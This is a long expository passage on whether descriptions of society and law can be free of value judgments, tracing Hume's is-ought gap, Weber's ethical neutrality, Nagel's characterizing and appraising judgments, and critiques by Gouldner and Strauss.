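# Can social science and law be described without value judgments?

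## What it means to call a description value-free

Value-freedom is the doctrine that people who study society or law can and should describe what others do and value without judging it good or bad. Its best-known advocate in social science was Max Weber, a German sociologist who wrote in the early twentieth century. Legal philosophers have a similar debate about whether anyone can explain what law is without relying on a view of what it ought to be.

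Suppose a landlord evicts a tenant, and three neighbours comment. The first says, "The eviction was unlawful." The second says, "Most people in the town think the eviction was unjust." The third says, "The eviction was unjust."

The neighbour who speaks about the town's opinion gives a description, a statement of how things are, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the speaker's feelings. A pollster could check it. If only a fifth of the town holds that opinion, the statement is false, even if the eviction was a disgrace. The neighbour who calls the eviction unjust makes a value judgment, a judgment that something is good, bad, right, wrong, better or worse. It is also a moral judgment, which is a value judgment about how people ought to act or how institutions ought to treat them. A lawyer who calls the landlord's letter badly drafted makes a value judgment but not a moral one.

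Reporting a value means saying that someone holds it, while endorsing it means expressing it as one's own. A landlord who thinks an eviction was fair can consistently agree that most of the town thinks it was unjust, but he would contradict himself if he agreed that it was unjust. A small change of wording can turn a report into an endorsement. A writer who says "The town believed that the eviction was unjust" only reports the town's view. If the writer replaces "believed" with "realised", he also endorses that view, because people can realise only what is true.

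"Unlawful" is harder to classify. A historian may use it to mean only that the eviction broke a rule the courts of the day enforced, and even a historian who despises the rule can use the word this way. A judge who uses the word is usually telling the landlord what he must do about the eviction. The legal philosopher John Finnis allows for both uses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, he writes that people can speak of law as a sheer social fact of power and practice, and also as a set of reasons for action.

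Finnis is a leading critic of value-free legal theory, but he accepts that descriptions of what particular people or societies value "can of course be value-free". The observer presumably thinks the inquiry is worth making, but that opinion need not enter the description, and he need not approve or disapprove of the values he reports. Finnis's objection applies to general theories of subjects such as law and friendship, in which the theorist has to choose which concepts to use.

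### What Hume's passage claims

Discussions of facts and values usually go back to one paragraph by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complains that every moralist he has read starts by reasoning in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs. Then, "of a sudden", every proposition contains an "ought" or an "ought not" instead of an "is" or an "is not". Hume calls the change imperceptible but extremely important. Because an "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", the moralist needs to explain it and to give a reason for "what seems altogether inconceivable", namely how anyone can deduce it from entirely different relations. Hume thinks that paying attention to this point will overturn "all the vulgar systems of morality"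 and show readers that the distinction between vice and virtue does not rest merely on the relations of objects, and that reason does not perceive it.

In *Hume on Is and Ought*, the philosopher Charles Pigden tries to establish exactly how much Hume's complaint about deduction covers. He starts from the inference "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife". Logical form alone does not make this valid, since "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form but a true premise and a false conclusion. The inference about Fritz is valid only if we add the meaning of "bachelor". Hume might therefore have meant that logic alone never leads from premises without an "ought" to a conclusion with one, or he might have meant the stronger claim that logic and definitions together never do.

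Pigden reads Hume as making the more modest claim. Hume does not argue for it, and his readers would not have asked him to, because logicians of the time taught that a valid conclusion contains nothing that its premises lack. The bolder claim would also require that moral words cannot be defined in non-moral terms, but Hume elsewhere defines virtue in such terms, as whatever mental action or quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation".

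In the case of the eviction, the premises might be that the law required two months' notice and that the landlord gave two weeks. It does not follow from these alone that he ought to have waited. The "ought" comes from a further premise, which few people would reject, that landlords ought to give the notice the law requires.

Even the modest version needs amending. In *Naturalism*, Pigden takes a counterexample from the logician Arthur Prior. From "Tea-drinking is common in England" it follows logically that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks, but the inference would be just as valid with "are hedgehogs" in place of "ought to be shot". Pigden calls an expression vacuous when any other of the same grammatical type could replace it throughout the conclusion without making the inference invalid.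 He says logicians can prove the amended thesis, that no non-vacuous "ought" follows from "is".

Not everyone reads Hume as stating a rule of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century interpretation extended his point about "ought" to all evaluative conclusions, and philosophers such as R. M. Hare called the result "Hume's Law". On a rival reading, Hume denies only that demonstrative reasoning can discover moral properties, and leaves open whether probable reasoning can support a moral conclusion. Others take him to mean that people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice through feeling, and can then infer particular moral conclusions from facts about how a character trait affects observers, as Hume often does himself. The term "is–ought gap" refers to the logical claim that no conclusion about what ought to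 be follows from premises only about what is, whether or not that was all Hume had in mind.

Hume makes a different claim in the paragraph just before. He asks readers to examine a wilful murder "in all lights" and look for the fact they call vice. They will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but they won't find the vice until they look within themselves and find a sentiment of disapproval. This claim is about where vice and virtue come from, and a person could reject it while accepting everything Hume says about deduction.

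### Four claims under one name

Dodd and Stern-Gillet (2010), in *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy*, complain that decades of familiarity have blurred these ideas together, along with the reasons for holding them. (The naturalistic fallacy is the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore's name for confusing goodness with some other property, such as pleasantness.) In arguments about social science, people who invoke the fact–value distinction may have any of four claims in mind:

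- No "ought" follows from "is".
- Every statement is either factual or evaluative, and none is both.
- Nobody can rationally assess a value judgment.
- Scientists should keep their value judgments out of their results.

A person can accept the is–ought gap without drawing any further conclusion about facts and values. Pigden points out that logic alone also cannot produce a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, yet nobody infers that there is a "fact/hedgehog distinction" or that remarks about hedgehogs are disguised commands. The same gap arises for every subject, because valid inference adds nothing new to the premises. It therefore gives no support to non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express feelings or issue commands and so are neither true nor false. Nor does it settle whether a statement can be both factual and evaluative. A logician may grant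 that "the eviction was cruel" both describes and condemns, and count it as a premise that already contains a value judgment. The rule that scientists should keep value judgments out of their results is itself an "ought", so by Hume's principle nobody can deduce it from a fact about logic.

Moore distinguished sharply between values and other facts. He thought goodness was a basic property that can't be analysed into anything else, but he also thought people can know that friendship and the contemplation of beauty are good. So a strict division between value judgments and other statements does not imply that value judgments can't be known. Nor does it imply that statements of one kind can never follow from statements of the other. The American philosopher John Searle argued that "Jones ought to pay Smith" follows from "Jones promised to pay Smith". Someone could accept that argument and still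 classify the promise as a fact and the duty as a value. They could also want scientists to publish both kinds of statement, as long as the scientists label each one.

The claim that reason cannot settle questions of value is closer to the is–ought gap. Non-cognitivists, who treat value judgments as something like exclamations, have to accept the gap because an exclamation cannot be the conclusion of a valid argument. But someone can hold the claim without accepting the gap. A believer might think that "right" means "commanded by God" and that only faith reveals what God commands. Given that definition, an "ought" does follow from an "is", yet argument still cannot settle what is right. Both he and the non-cognitivist can accept that some statements mix fact and value, since a word like "cruel" might report suffering and express disgust at once. Neither has any special reason to care whether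 scientists include their moral opinions in what they publish.

The rule for scientists, usually called the value-free ideal, can rest on reasons unrelated to moral scepticism. In *Values in Social Science*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas says the worry behind it is wishful thinking. Her worst case is the psychologist Cyril Burt, who was so sure that intelligence is inherited that, on her account, he invented data on identical twins raised apart. A researcher who believes that reason can settle moral questions, or even that facts about human nature entail the answers, has as much cause as anyone to fear that sort of error. If she also believes that some words mix fact and value, she can advise her colleagues to avoid them.

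Finnis accepts Hume's is–ought gap but rejects the idea that values are beyond rational assessment, so it is no use asking whether someone is for or against Hume. In Finnis's theory, knowing that one could, say, save a life is "a datum (not really a premise)" for understanding that doing so would be good, and the basic principles of practical reasoning are underived. In *The Principles of Natural Law*, McInerny lists strict observance of the fact–value distinction when deriving natural law precepts among the marks of the view Finnis shares with Germain Grisez. Finnis wants theorists to make their valuations openly and submit them to "rational scrutiny and debate".

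Hume does not fit the caricature either. On Pigden's reading, he thinks that whether a moral judgment is correct depends on what people would approve of if they were well informed and unbiased, so misinformation or self-interest can lead someone to judge wrongly. The two men seriously disagree about whether reason alone can discover what is good, but not about whether an "ought" follows from an "is".

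### Where a value could enter a study

If a sociologist studies evictions in the same town, her own values or those of her funders could enter her work at five points.

1. The question: she studies evictions and not, say, the finances of small landlords.
2. The concepts: she decides whether a tenant who leaves after a threat, before any court order, counts as evicted.
3. The wording: she writes "evicted", "displaced" or "thrown out".
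4. The standard of proof: she decides how much evidence is enough to conclude that evictions make families homeless.
5. The use made of the result: the town council changes the law, or leaves it alone.

Nearly everyone accepts that values influence which questions researchers study. Douglas calls the importance of values in shaping the direction and methods of research "widely acknowledged and uncontroversial", and she cites Weber's 1904 observation that human culture is too complex to study without some idea of what is significant in it. Nearly everyone also accepts moral limits on method, such as protecting the people under study. Stanley Milgram told his volunteers that he was studying pain and learning when he was testing their obedience to authority, and psychologists still argue over whether the knowledge justified the deceit. Values of this kind can stop a study or change its design,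 but they do not determine its findings. Douglas objects when a researcher designs the method so that it can produce only one answer, and defenders of the value-free ideal would object too.

Both sides also agree that using a result requires value judgments, because facts alone don't establish what ought to be done (the is–ought gap). If the sociologist found that evictions double the risk of homelessness, the councillors would still have to decide how much that matters compared with a landlord's claim to his property.

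The dispute is over concepts, wording and the standard of proof, and it concerns only moral and social values. Scientists also value simplicity, explanatory power and accurate prediction. Douglas notes that the value-free ideal was never meant to exclude these, though some philosophers doubt that the two kinds of value can be cleanly separated.

A defender of the ideal can reply that the sociologist may define "eviction" as she likes, provided she states the definition and counts by it. Critics answer that choosing some definitions requires a moral view. Douglas gives the example of "involuntary unemployment". Economists who use the term must decide whether a person who turns down dangerous or menial work is unemployed by choice, which Douglas regards as a moral decision.

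A description's wording may include thick terms, such as "cruel" or "corrupt", which seem to describe and evaluate at once. Some propose replacing these with neutral words, but others doubt that a neutral word will always pick out the same thing. The doubters can point to an account, cited by Douglas, that sociologists in the 1970s began to see general patterns of harm once they had the term "spousal abuse".

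Setting a standard of proof is difficult because evidence rarely settles a general claim for certain. Someone has to judge when there is enough evidence, and wrongly accepting or rejecting the claim may hurt people. Critics of the value-free ideal think the researcher must weigh those harms before she draws her conclusion. Its defenders think she should state how strong the evidence is and let the council weigh the harms.

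## Weber's and Nagel's case for value-free social science

Economists in Germany quarreled openly over the value-free ideal shortly before the First World War, in what historians call the Werturteilsstreit (value judgment dispute). Their society, the Verein für Socialpolitik (Association for Social Policy), recommended laws to improve the lives of the poor. Its leading figure, Gustav Schmoller, regarded economics as an ethical science and thought that economists who gave up value judgments would have nothing useful to say about social problems. Weber and the economist Werner Sombart, a generation younger, replied that economists can establish facts and causes but never what ought to be. The two sides clashed at the Verein's meeting in Vienna in 1909, and in 1913 members wrote statements on the question for private circulation.

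In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), Weber wrote that moral indifference has nothing to do with scientific objectivity, and he left his colleagues free to care about reform. The essay set out the policy of a journal that he, Sombart and Edgar Jaffé had just taken over. Weber wrote that most of its regular contributors wanted to protect the health of labourers and give them a larger share of the country's wealth and culture. The new editors would let contributors defend their ideals if they stated the standards by which they judged and showed readers where the investigator falls silent and "the evaluating and acting person begins to speak".

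### The rule and Weber's reasons for it

Weber stated the rule most fully in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), which grew out of his contribution to the Verein's debate. He asked investigators to keep establishing facts separate from their own judgments of whether those facts are satisfactory. The facts include what people value. A historian may find that a religious conviction greatly influenced economic life without sharing or even respecting that conviction. Weber found it almost inconceivable that critics thought he was forbidding the study of values.

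Weber's main reason is that whether a norm is valid and whether an empirical statement is true are logically different questions, and answering one does not answer the other. He points out that Florentine bankers often divided up fortunes in ways that contradict the multiplication table. A historian can explain how they arrived at their figures, but that doesn't make the figures correct. Similarly, a complete account of why a society came to approve of moneylending would not show whether moneylending is acceptable.

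Weber doesn't base this rule on moral disagreement. People also disagree about facts, he says, and they might agree that a man is a scoundrel more readily than specialists agree on how to read a damaged inscription. He leaves it to philosophers to decide whether an ethical judgment has more authority than a preference for blondes over brunettes. He believes that ultimate values are at war, like God and the Devil, and that no science can decide between them. But the rule could hold without that belief, because even if reason can show which values are right, a sociologist doesn't show it by counting evictions or tracing their causes.

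Whether professors should voice their values in lectures is a separate question, which Weber says no science can answer because it depends on what one thinks universities are for. He thought they should not. Students had to attend certain lectures to advance their careers and could not answer back. Professors were free from outside control because of their special training, and no such training qualifies anyone for prophecy. In *Science as a Vocation* (1917), a Munich lecture, Weber says that scholars achieve something lasting only through strict specialisation, and that a sociologist who strays into a neighbouring field can at best offer its experts useful questions. If a professor's authority is that limited, it hardly extends to telling students how to live. He can voice his values in newspapers and at public meetings, like any other citizen.

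Weber also doubted that German universities could hold a fair debate about values. Professors could not freely discuss whether the monarchy in its current form served the nation, and Schmoller had declared Marxists and "Manchesterites" (believers in free markets) unfit for university posts. One eminent jurist opposed excluding socialists but would have excluded anarchists, on the grounds that people who denied that any law was valid could not teach it. Weber thought that an anarchist can be a good legal scholar, and that because he does not share the assumptions his colleagues find self-evident, he may notice problems in them that his colleagues miss. "Fundamental doubt is the father of knowledge," Weber writes. He argues that a jurist does not have to prove the value of law, just as a doctor does not have to prove that prolonging life is always desirable.

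If the anarchist can state correctly what German law requires of a tenant, nobody needs to endorse the law to report it. The example is strong because the anarchist rejects the whole legal system, not just one rule. But it covers only reports of one country's law, and Finnis's objection concerns general theories of what law is.

The rule also excludes some practices that look neutral. A lecturer can push his opinions by "letting the facts speak for themselves", which Weber calls the most abhorrent abuse. He preferred openly passionate lecturers such as the historian Heinrich von Treitschke, since their listeners could allow for the bias. Taking a position halfway between the parties does not make a scholar objective either, because a compromise between two value judgments is another value judgment, and evidence supports it no better than either extreme.

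### What science can still say about values

Suppose a town council wants to prevent evictions by freezing rents. On Weber's account, a social scientist can tell the councillors whether a freeze is likely to work and how it will harm other things they value, for instance if landlords stop making repairs. She can also point out that their aims are inconsistent if they also want private investors to build more homes for rent. She may even help them discover the general principle behind their policy, since people often misjudge their own principles as well as their opponents'. But as a scientist she can't tell them whether having fewer evictions is worth leaving more homes in disrepair.

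Weber applies this limit to the syndicalists, revolutionary trade unionists who put their faith in the general strike. A scholar might prove to a syndicalist that his strike will fail and that the backlash will leave workers worse off. If the syndicalist is striking to improve workers' position, he now has a reason to stop. But if he is striking to stay true to his convictions and awaken them in others, the evidence doesn't show that he is wrong to strike. Weber thinks the scholar has finished his job once he has put the syndicalist's position in its most consistent form and investigated its preconditions and consequences.

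Weber did not think this made politics a technical matter. He observes that people who appear to agree on an end often turn out to have meant different things by it once they discuss the means. Some problems look technical only because a goal seems self-evident. He thought it was the job of science to question what people conventionally treat as obvious, and he reminded Schmoller's generation that they had once done so.

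The British economist Lionel Robbins built the same division into the definition of his subject. *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) defines economics as the study of human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. Economists take the ends as given. They can tell a government what it must give up to get what it wants, but as economists they have no opinion on what it should want. Robbins thought economic analysis could often settle disagreements about means, but that people had to fight out disagreements about ends or learn to live with them.

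Robbins used the rule against a popular argument for redistribution. Many economists held that an extra pound brings less satisfaction the richer its owner is, and concluded that moving money from rich to poor increases society's total satisfaction. Robbins objected that observation can show which of two things a person prefers, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. The economists had assumed that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, which he regarded as an ethical assumption. He said that economists who favoured redistribution were relying on more than economics, but he did not say that redistribution was wrong.

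Robbins was right that the argument needed an extra premise, and that its supporters had presented it as a scientific result. But the premise may not be a value judgment. "A starving man gains more from a loaf than a millionaire does" looks like a factual claim, though a hard one to test. Robbins's argument shows that economists lacked evidence for such comparisons, but a claim can lack evidence without being a value judgment.

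### Value relevance and ideal types

Weber thought that social scientists' values guide what they study. Reality has endless detail, he says, and nobody could finish describing even a single act of exchange. Researchers have to decide which details are worth knowing, and they can't use general laws to decide. Buying and selling had the same general features in antiquity as they have now, but economists are interested in how exchange has become so widespread that it shapes the whole of modern life. Their own and their readers' values make this worth studying. "The concept of culture is a value-concept," Weber writes. He called this connection between values and subject matter "value relevance", an idea he took from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert.

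A subject can be relevant to a value without anyone judging the subject good or bad. A monarchist and a republican may both want to know why a king fell from power. Their reasons differ, and one of them may welcome the fall, but they can look for its causes in the same archives and agree on what they find.

Researchers analyze the material they have selected using what Weber called ideal types, which are deliberately exaggerated pictures of things such as a bureaucracy or a free market. The researcher accentuates certain features, fits them together consistently, and compares actual cases with the result. Real shopkeepers do not always seek the highest profit, but a model in which they do can help an economist see where habit or loyalty affected their choices. "Ideal" here means only that the type exists as an idea, and Weber remarks that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions.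 He likewise sorted forms of domination into legal, traditional and charismatic types, although Finnis argues that this classification depends on judgments about what is reasonable.

### Nagel's two kinds of value judgment

The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defended value-free social science without relying on Weber's theory of culture. In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, a section of *The Structure of Science* (1961), he grants that social scientists choose their subjects because of their values, but he denies that this sets them apart from other scientists. An economist who values free markets may study what keeps them going, just as a physiologist may study what keeps the human body at a constant temperature because that question interests him more than others. Neither man's interest has any bearing on whether he has assessed his evidence properly. Nagel adds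 that we might not care about the tides or the planets if we weren't human.

This answers the claim that a value-laden choice of subject must by itself bias the findings. But an economist who prizes free markets may still look harder for evidence in their favour, and Nagel agrees that social scientists often bring their values into their analyses. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal and others have recommended that researchers state their values openly. Nagel thinks this would help but calls it close to "a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of their assumptions. He puts more trust in criticism by researchers with different values, though he admits that this works less well in social science than in physics.

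Critics can remove a bias only if they can tell it apart from a finding. Nagel therefore needs to show that fact and value are separable even in descriptions of human conduct, where many words seem to express both. He does so by distinguishing two things that people call value judgments. A characterizing value judgment estimates how far some recognised condition is present in a particular case. An appraising value judgment expresses approval or disapproval, and only this kind is a value judgment in the usual sense.

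Nagel uses anaemia to illustrate the difference between characterizing and appraising. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, and so is less able to keep its temperature steady. The normal number varies with the animal's age and the altitude at which it lives, so an investigator has to use judgment to decide whether an animal is anaemic. When he makes that judgment, he characterizes the animal. If he also says that anaemia is undesirable, or that it is a pity this animal has it, he appraises. He can characterize without appraising, and a researcher who needed anaemic mice for an experiment might be pleased to find one. But an investigator can't consistently deplore an animal's anaemia unless he can first establish, independently of his regret, that the animal is anaemic.

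Nagel applies the distinction to an example from the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who held that a sociologist of religion can't help evaluating, since he has to recognise the difference between mercenary and non-mercenary attitudes to the gods. Nagel accepts that the sociologist has to recognise the difference, but says this commits the sociologist to no more than a diagnosis commits the physiologist. "Mercenary" usually expresses disapproval as well, but so do some of the words physicists use, such as "inaccurate" for a clock or "inefficient" for a pump, and nobody infers from this that physics cannot be value-free.

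The comparison with clocks works because someone indifferent to punctuality could still test a clock's accuracy by counting the seconds it loses in a day. For "mercenary", Nagel concedes that the sociologist may have to rely on a "total impression" of how a community behaves and may be unable to say exactly what his decision rests on. This is awkward for Nagel, because if the sociologist can't state his grounds, neither he nor his readers can rule out that his disapproval influenced how he sorted the cases. Nagel is suitably cautious in concluding only that he finds no good reason to think that separating the two kinds of judgment is impossible in principle. He has not shown that critics will fail to find a word for which it is impossible.

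Nagel is more convincing when he defends Weber's claim that science can assess means. Critics had objected that no statement about means is neutral, because people attach value to means as well as to ends. Nagel imagines a man who needs a car and could borrow the money from a bank or from friends. He hates being indebted to friends, so he goes to the bank. His feelings explain his choice, but the statement that either loan would have paid for the car is true regardless of how he feels.

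### Gouldner's charge that value freedom serves sociologists

By the time Nagel wrote, value freedom was the accepted doctrine of American sociology. Alvin Gouldner attacked it in his 1961 presidential address to the Society for the Study of Social Problems. In *Anti-Minotaur* (1962), he declines to discuss the logical arguments, which he compares to the case for solipsism because he finds both absurd but hard to refute. He asks instead what the doctrine does for the people who hold it, as a sociologist would ask about the beliefs of nurses or taxi drivers.

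Gouldner says the doctrine of value-free social science reduced conflict in Weber's Germany. Junior lecturers' pay depended on how many students they attracted, and Weber had complained that professors who preached drew bigger crowds. A ban on preaching would restrain this competition. It would also let academics with violently opposed politics work together, and it would give the state less reason to interfere with universities. Gouldner had little sympathy with that last motive. He compares professors who silence themselves so that the government won't silence them to people who commit suicide to avoid being murdered.

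Gouldner thought that in the America of his day the doctrine mostly helped sociologists avoid trouble. It allowed some to sell their skills to any buyer, including cigarette companies, even though they knew about the cancer research. It allowed others, who were afraid to criticise powerful institutions, to describe their silence as a professional duty. He believed that many had tacitly given up social criticism in exchange for independence and public support. Horowitz, in *Social Science Objectivity and Value Neutrality* (1962), made a related complaint about functionalists, who explain institutions by what they contribute to the working of society as a whole. Functionalists claimed to be neutral, he says, but there is "a sure moral undercurrent" in treating the social scientist as a diagnostician and society as a patient.

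Gouldner also credits the doctrine with freeing sociology from political parties in Europe and from clergymen in the United States. In his view, sociologists who learned from it to suspend the moral reflexes they had grown up with could later form better moral judgments, but most of them wasted the chance.

Gouldner's account of sociologists' motives is plausible but untested, because it relies on his own observations of the profession and on Weber's remarks about German universities. Even if it is accurate, it does not show that the rule is wrong, since people can have selfish reasons for following a good rule. Nagel makes a similar point against those who say that a thinker's social position determines what counts as valid for him. Two labourers can generally dig a ditch faster than one, whatever the social class of the person who says so. Weber had already written that powerful interest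 groups hid their partisanship behind a false neutrality, and that this was no argument against real neutrality. Gouldner himself says that Weber's actual views would embarrass many of the sociologists who invoked his name.

Gouldner also argues that, whatever anyone's motives, a sociologist's values unavoidably influence which problems he selects, which hypotheses and concepts he prefers, and which ones he neglects. He thinks the only choice is whether to express those values honestly or to perform "a vain ritual of moral neutrality". If complete neutrality is impossible, he asks, how can it be anyone's duty? Weber's answer was that nobody fulfils the moral law perfectly either, and it still binds us. That is a good answer as long as researchers can get closer to neutrality by trying, as judges can with impartiality. It would not help if the concepts themselves had no neutral version.

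### Hammersley's defence of Weber

Martyn Hammersley, a British specialist in research methods, thinks that sociologists gave up on Weber because they misread him. Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, points out that Weber wanted researchers to be neutral only about practical values, meaning what is good or bad about the actions and institutions they study, and not about truth or honesty. Researchers can keep their practical values, but they should not make serving those values the aim of their research, and they should try to limit the bias those values cause. By bias Hammersley means the influence of anything irrelevant to the task at hand, as when an interviewer hires someone for being a friend. On this definition, trying to be neutral can be worthwhile even if it only partly succeeds.

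Hammersley does not share Weber's pessimism about reason. He thinks people can argue rationally about which values should take priority, unless "rational" means deducing conclusions from premises that cannot be doubted. His defence therefore rests on a claim about expertise rather than on scepticism about values. Social scientists know more than other people about some facts, but they have no special authority on what is good. A sociologist who presents a policy recommendation as though her research had proved it claims an authority she lacks. She may say what follows if one accepts a certain value, as long as she makes the condition clear.

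Hammersley also asks what would replace neutrality. Some sociologists have proposed that researchers should act like lawyers, each making the best case for one side. He replies that the poor will go without an advocate if clients have to pay, and so will groups that sociologists dislike if sociologists choose their own clients. Policy questions are also rarely as simple as guilty or not guilty, and the public would have less reason to trust or fund researchers who had announced that they were advocates.

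These are serious objections to organised advocacy, but Gouldner had asked for something milder. He wanted sociologists to be open about the values that would influence their work anyway, which a researcher can do without advocating for anyone. Hammersley has mainly one argument against this proposal, which is that people who set out to reach value conclusions are more likely to distort the facts. That is reasonable to expect, but he offers no measurements to support it.

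### Whether values stop at the choice of subject

Defenders of value-free social science often say that values influence only the choice of subject. Nagel's reply about the physiologist fits this description, but Weber concedes more. In the 1904 essay he says that there is no analysis of culture independent of one-sided viewpoints, according to which social phenomena are "selected, analyzed and organized". Someone who builds an ideal type of capitalism has to decide which features to accentuate, and his sense of what matters about capitalism will guide that decision. Weber also says that the importance we give to economic causes depends on which elements of an event we find significant. So values affect both the concepts and the search for causes, as Gouldner claimed.

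Weber can still limit the role of values, but the limit now falls between the question and the answer. Values may determine the whole question, including the terms in which the researcher asks it, without determining the answer. He says that a sound proof in social science should convince even a Chinese reader who has no feeling for the European moral ideals that prompted the research.

Hammersley's example of poverty shows how this could work. Suppose everyone's income in a country doubles while prices stay the same. If "poor" means unable to afford enough food and shelter, poverty may disappear. If it means having less than 60 per cent of the median income, exactly as many people are poor as before. The definition a person prefers may well depend on how much he cares about inequality, but he can check both results and has to accept both. Hammersley says a neutral researcher should explore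 what follows from different definitions and not promote one as the only valid one.

This only works if researchers state the definition along with the result. A researcher who uses the food-and-shelter definition but announces only that poverty has ended has taken a side, because many readers will assume she means poverty in the sense they care about. She also can't try every definition, so she has to judge which ones deserve attention. Hammersley admits that Weber did not deal very effectively with how researchers should choose between value-relevant frameworks. He mentions the complaint that researchers who work for governments and companies have used neutrality as cover, and replies that the fault lies in their choice of frameworks. The reply is fair, but it shows how little neutrality guarantees. If researchers studied only the housing questions that landlords wanted answered, each study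 could be accurate and value-free, but together they would still give a lopsided picture.

Weber knew that a concept could contain an unnoticed value judgment. Writers of his time liked to explain customs and institutions by how well "adapted" they were. Weber says that the few Indians who lived around Salt Lake were, in the biological sense, as well or as badly adapted as the many Mormons who came later. One person may see the Mormons' numbers and achievements as proof of their superiority, another may prefer the desert as it was, and no science can refute either view. Weber advised his colleagues to drop the word "adapted". He accepted "progress" where someone had fixed the goal in advance. Medieval builders made technical progress when they found a better way to support a vault, and a historian can say so without ranking Gothic churches above Romanesque ones.

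Social scientists can put Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising into practice by defining a word by a stated standard, or else giving the word up. This works for "poverty" and "eviction" because someone who rejects the values behind a definition can still apply it and get the same count. It would fail for a word that people could apply correctly to new cases only if they shared, or at least imagined, the evaluation it expresses. Strauss begins his attack on Weber with words he thought were of this kind, such as "cruelty".

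## The case that descriptions of society already evaluate it

Leo Strauss devotes the second chapter of *Natural Right and History* (1953) to Weber. He imagines a writer describing a concentration camp while obeying Weber's rule against value judgments. The writer may report everything an onlooker could have seen the guards do, and may analyse their motives, but he may not mention cruelty. Strauss says that every reader who isn't completely stupid will see that the guards were cruel, and that the writer, who sees it too, is suppressing something he knows. Strauss calls this intellectual dishonesty, using one of Weber's favourite terms. He compares the rule to a childish game in which you lose if you say certain words, while your playmates keep tempting you to say them.

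Weber once wrote that the West might end up with nobody but "specialists without spirit or vision and voluptuaries without heart", and then said that such judgments did not belong in a purely historical work. Strauss objects that a description without them is inaccurate. If people are spiritually empty, he argues, a social scientist ought to describe them that way, and one who can't recognise spiritual emptiness is as unfit for his job as a blind man who analyses paintings. This objection would stand even if historians had no duty to condemn anyone.

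Weber did not keep to his own rule against value judgments in social science. Strauss collects phrases from his writings such as "incomparable grandeur" and "crude and abstruse notions", and he thinks Weber could not have avoided such language. For example, Weber noted that Puritanism had harmed some of the arts. According to Strauss, this is worth saying only because a genuine and high religion caused high art to dry up, and nobody would care if a feeble superstition had led people to produce trash.

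The Norwegian sociologist Ragnvald Kalleberg, in *Can Normative Disputes Be Settled Rationally?*, finds a similar inconsistency in the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton explained norms by the feelings and sanctions that keep them in force, and did not discuss whether people have good reasons for them. Yet in his essay on self-fulfilling prophecies he criticised racial and class discrimination, accused people of "moral alchemy" and discussed reforms. Kalleberg also thinks Merton's approach made his descriptions incomplete. When German physics excluded the work of Jewish scientists, those scientists and some of their colleagues reacted with scorn. Kalleberg says they had compelling reasons to object and were not merely upset that someone had broken a custom.

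These examples show that Weber and Merton broke the rule, but they don't show that it is impossible to keep. Weber could have deleted "incomparable grandeur" without changing any claim about causes. He could also have explained his interest in Puritan art by its value relevance, and reported only that Puritans wrote less poetry. If he meant that they wrote worse poetry, he would have had to drop the claim or attribute it to critics. Merton could have reported the physicists' reasons in full without saying whether they were good ones. Kalleberg is right that a sociologist who mentions only the physicists' feelings leaves something out, but the missing part is a fact about the physicists.

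Strauss also discusses a historian who compares a statesman's decisions with what a perfectly rational person would have done in his place, and finds one blunder after another. Weber admitted that this comparison involves evaluation, but he treated it as a temporary step toward a causal explanation. Strauss finds it absurd to expect the historian to then forget the blunders he couldn't help noticing. He is right that calling the statesman inept is a value judgment. But the standard comes from the statesman's own aims, so even enemies who welcome his failure can agree that he was inept. Weber accepted judgments of this kind when he allowed historians to say that medieval builders had made technical progress.

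Strauss is less convincing when he says that sociologists can't see prostitution at all unless they see that it is degrading. A sociologist who denies that it is degrading can identify the same transactions by asking who paid whom for sex.

Strauss's most interesting charge is that the fear of value judgments led Weber into factual error. Weber argued that Calvinist theology was a major cause of the spirit of capitalism. But the belief that had this effect was an interpretation of predestination that Calvin rejected and his later followers adopted. Strauss says Weber should have written that a corruption of Calvin's theology led to the capitalist spirit, and that his taboo on value judgments prevented him. The correction is worth making, but Weber could have made it without judging either doctrine, by writing that the later one contradicted Calvin's. Nagel would call that statement a characterizing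 judgment, and even someone who thought the later doctrine an improvement could confirm it by reading both.

Defenders of Weber also have a good reply to the camp example, based partly on Strauss's own claim that readers of the strictly factual account will see the cruelty for themselves. If Strauss is right, the account must already contain the facts that make the guards cruel, for instance that they beat prisoners who had done nothing and laughed about it. The word "cruel" would add the writer's verdict but no further facts about what happened. The writer doesn't have to hide that verdict, either. Weber let contributors to his journal defend their ideals if they marked where they stopped investigating, so the writer could describe the beatings in one paragraph and condemn them in the next.

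This works for a few beatings but not for a history of a whole system of camps. The historian can't describe every act, and she will want to say that one commandant was crueller than another, or that the guards became crueller as the war went on. She needs a general word for that, so a defender of value-free history has to find a neutral one that covers the same acts.

### Whether "cruel" divides into a description and an attitude

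The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought anyone can separate a thick term into a description and an attitude towards what it describes. "Murdered" is a good first test. The philosopher of science Alexander Rosenberg, in *Facts and Values in the Human Sciences*, contrasts "Lincoln was killed" with "Lincoln was murdered". Both report the same death, but a speaker who says "murdered" also judges whether it ought to have happened.

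Hare's division between description and evaluation works well for "murdered". The descriptive part is more than "killed", because soldiers and careless drivers also kill people, but "Booth shot Lincoln dead on purpose, and no law permitted it" supplies the rest. John Wilkes Booth, who considered Lincoln a tyrant, could have accepted every word of that sentence and still denied that he had done wrong. A historian who despises the courts of the day can also use "murder" in its legal sense, for whatever those courts classed as murder. In the moral sense, two people who agree on all the facts, including that Brutus killed Caesar, may still disagree about whether he murdered him.

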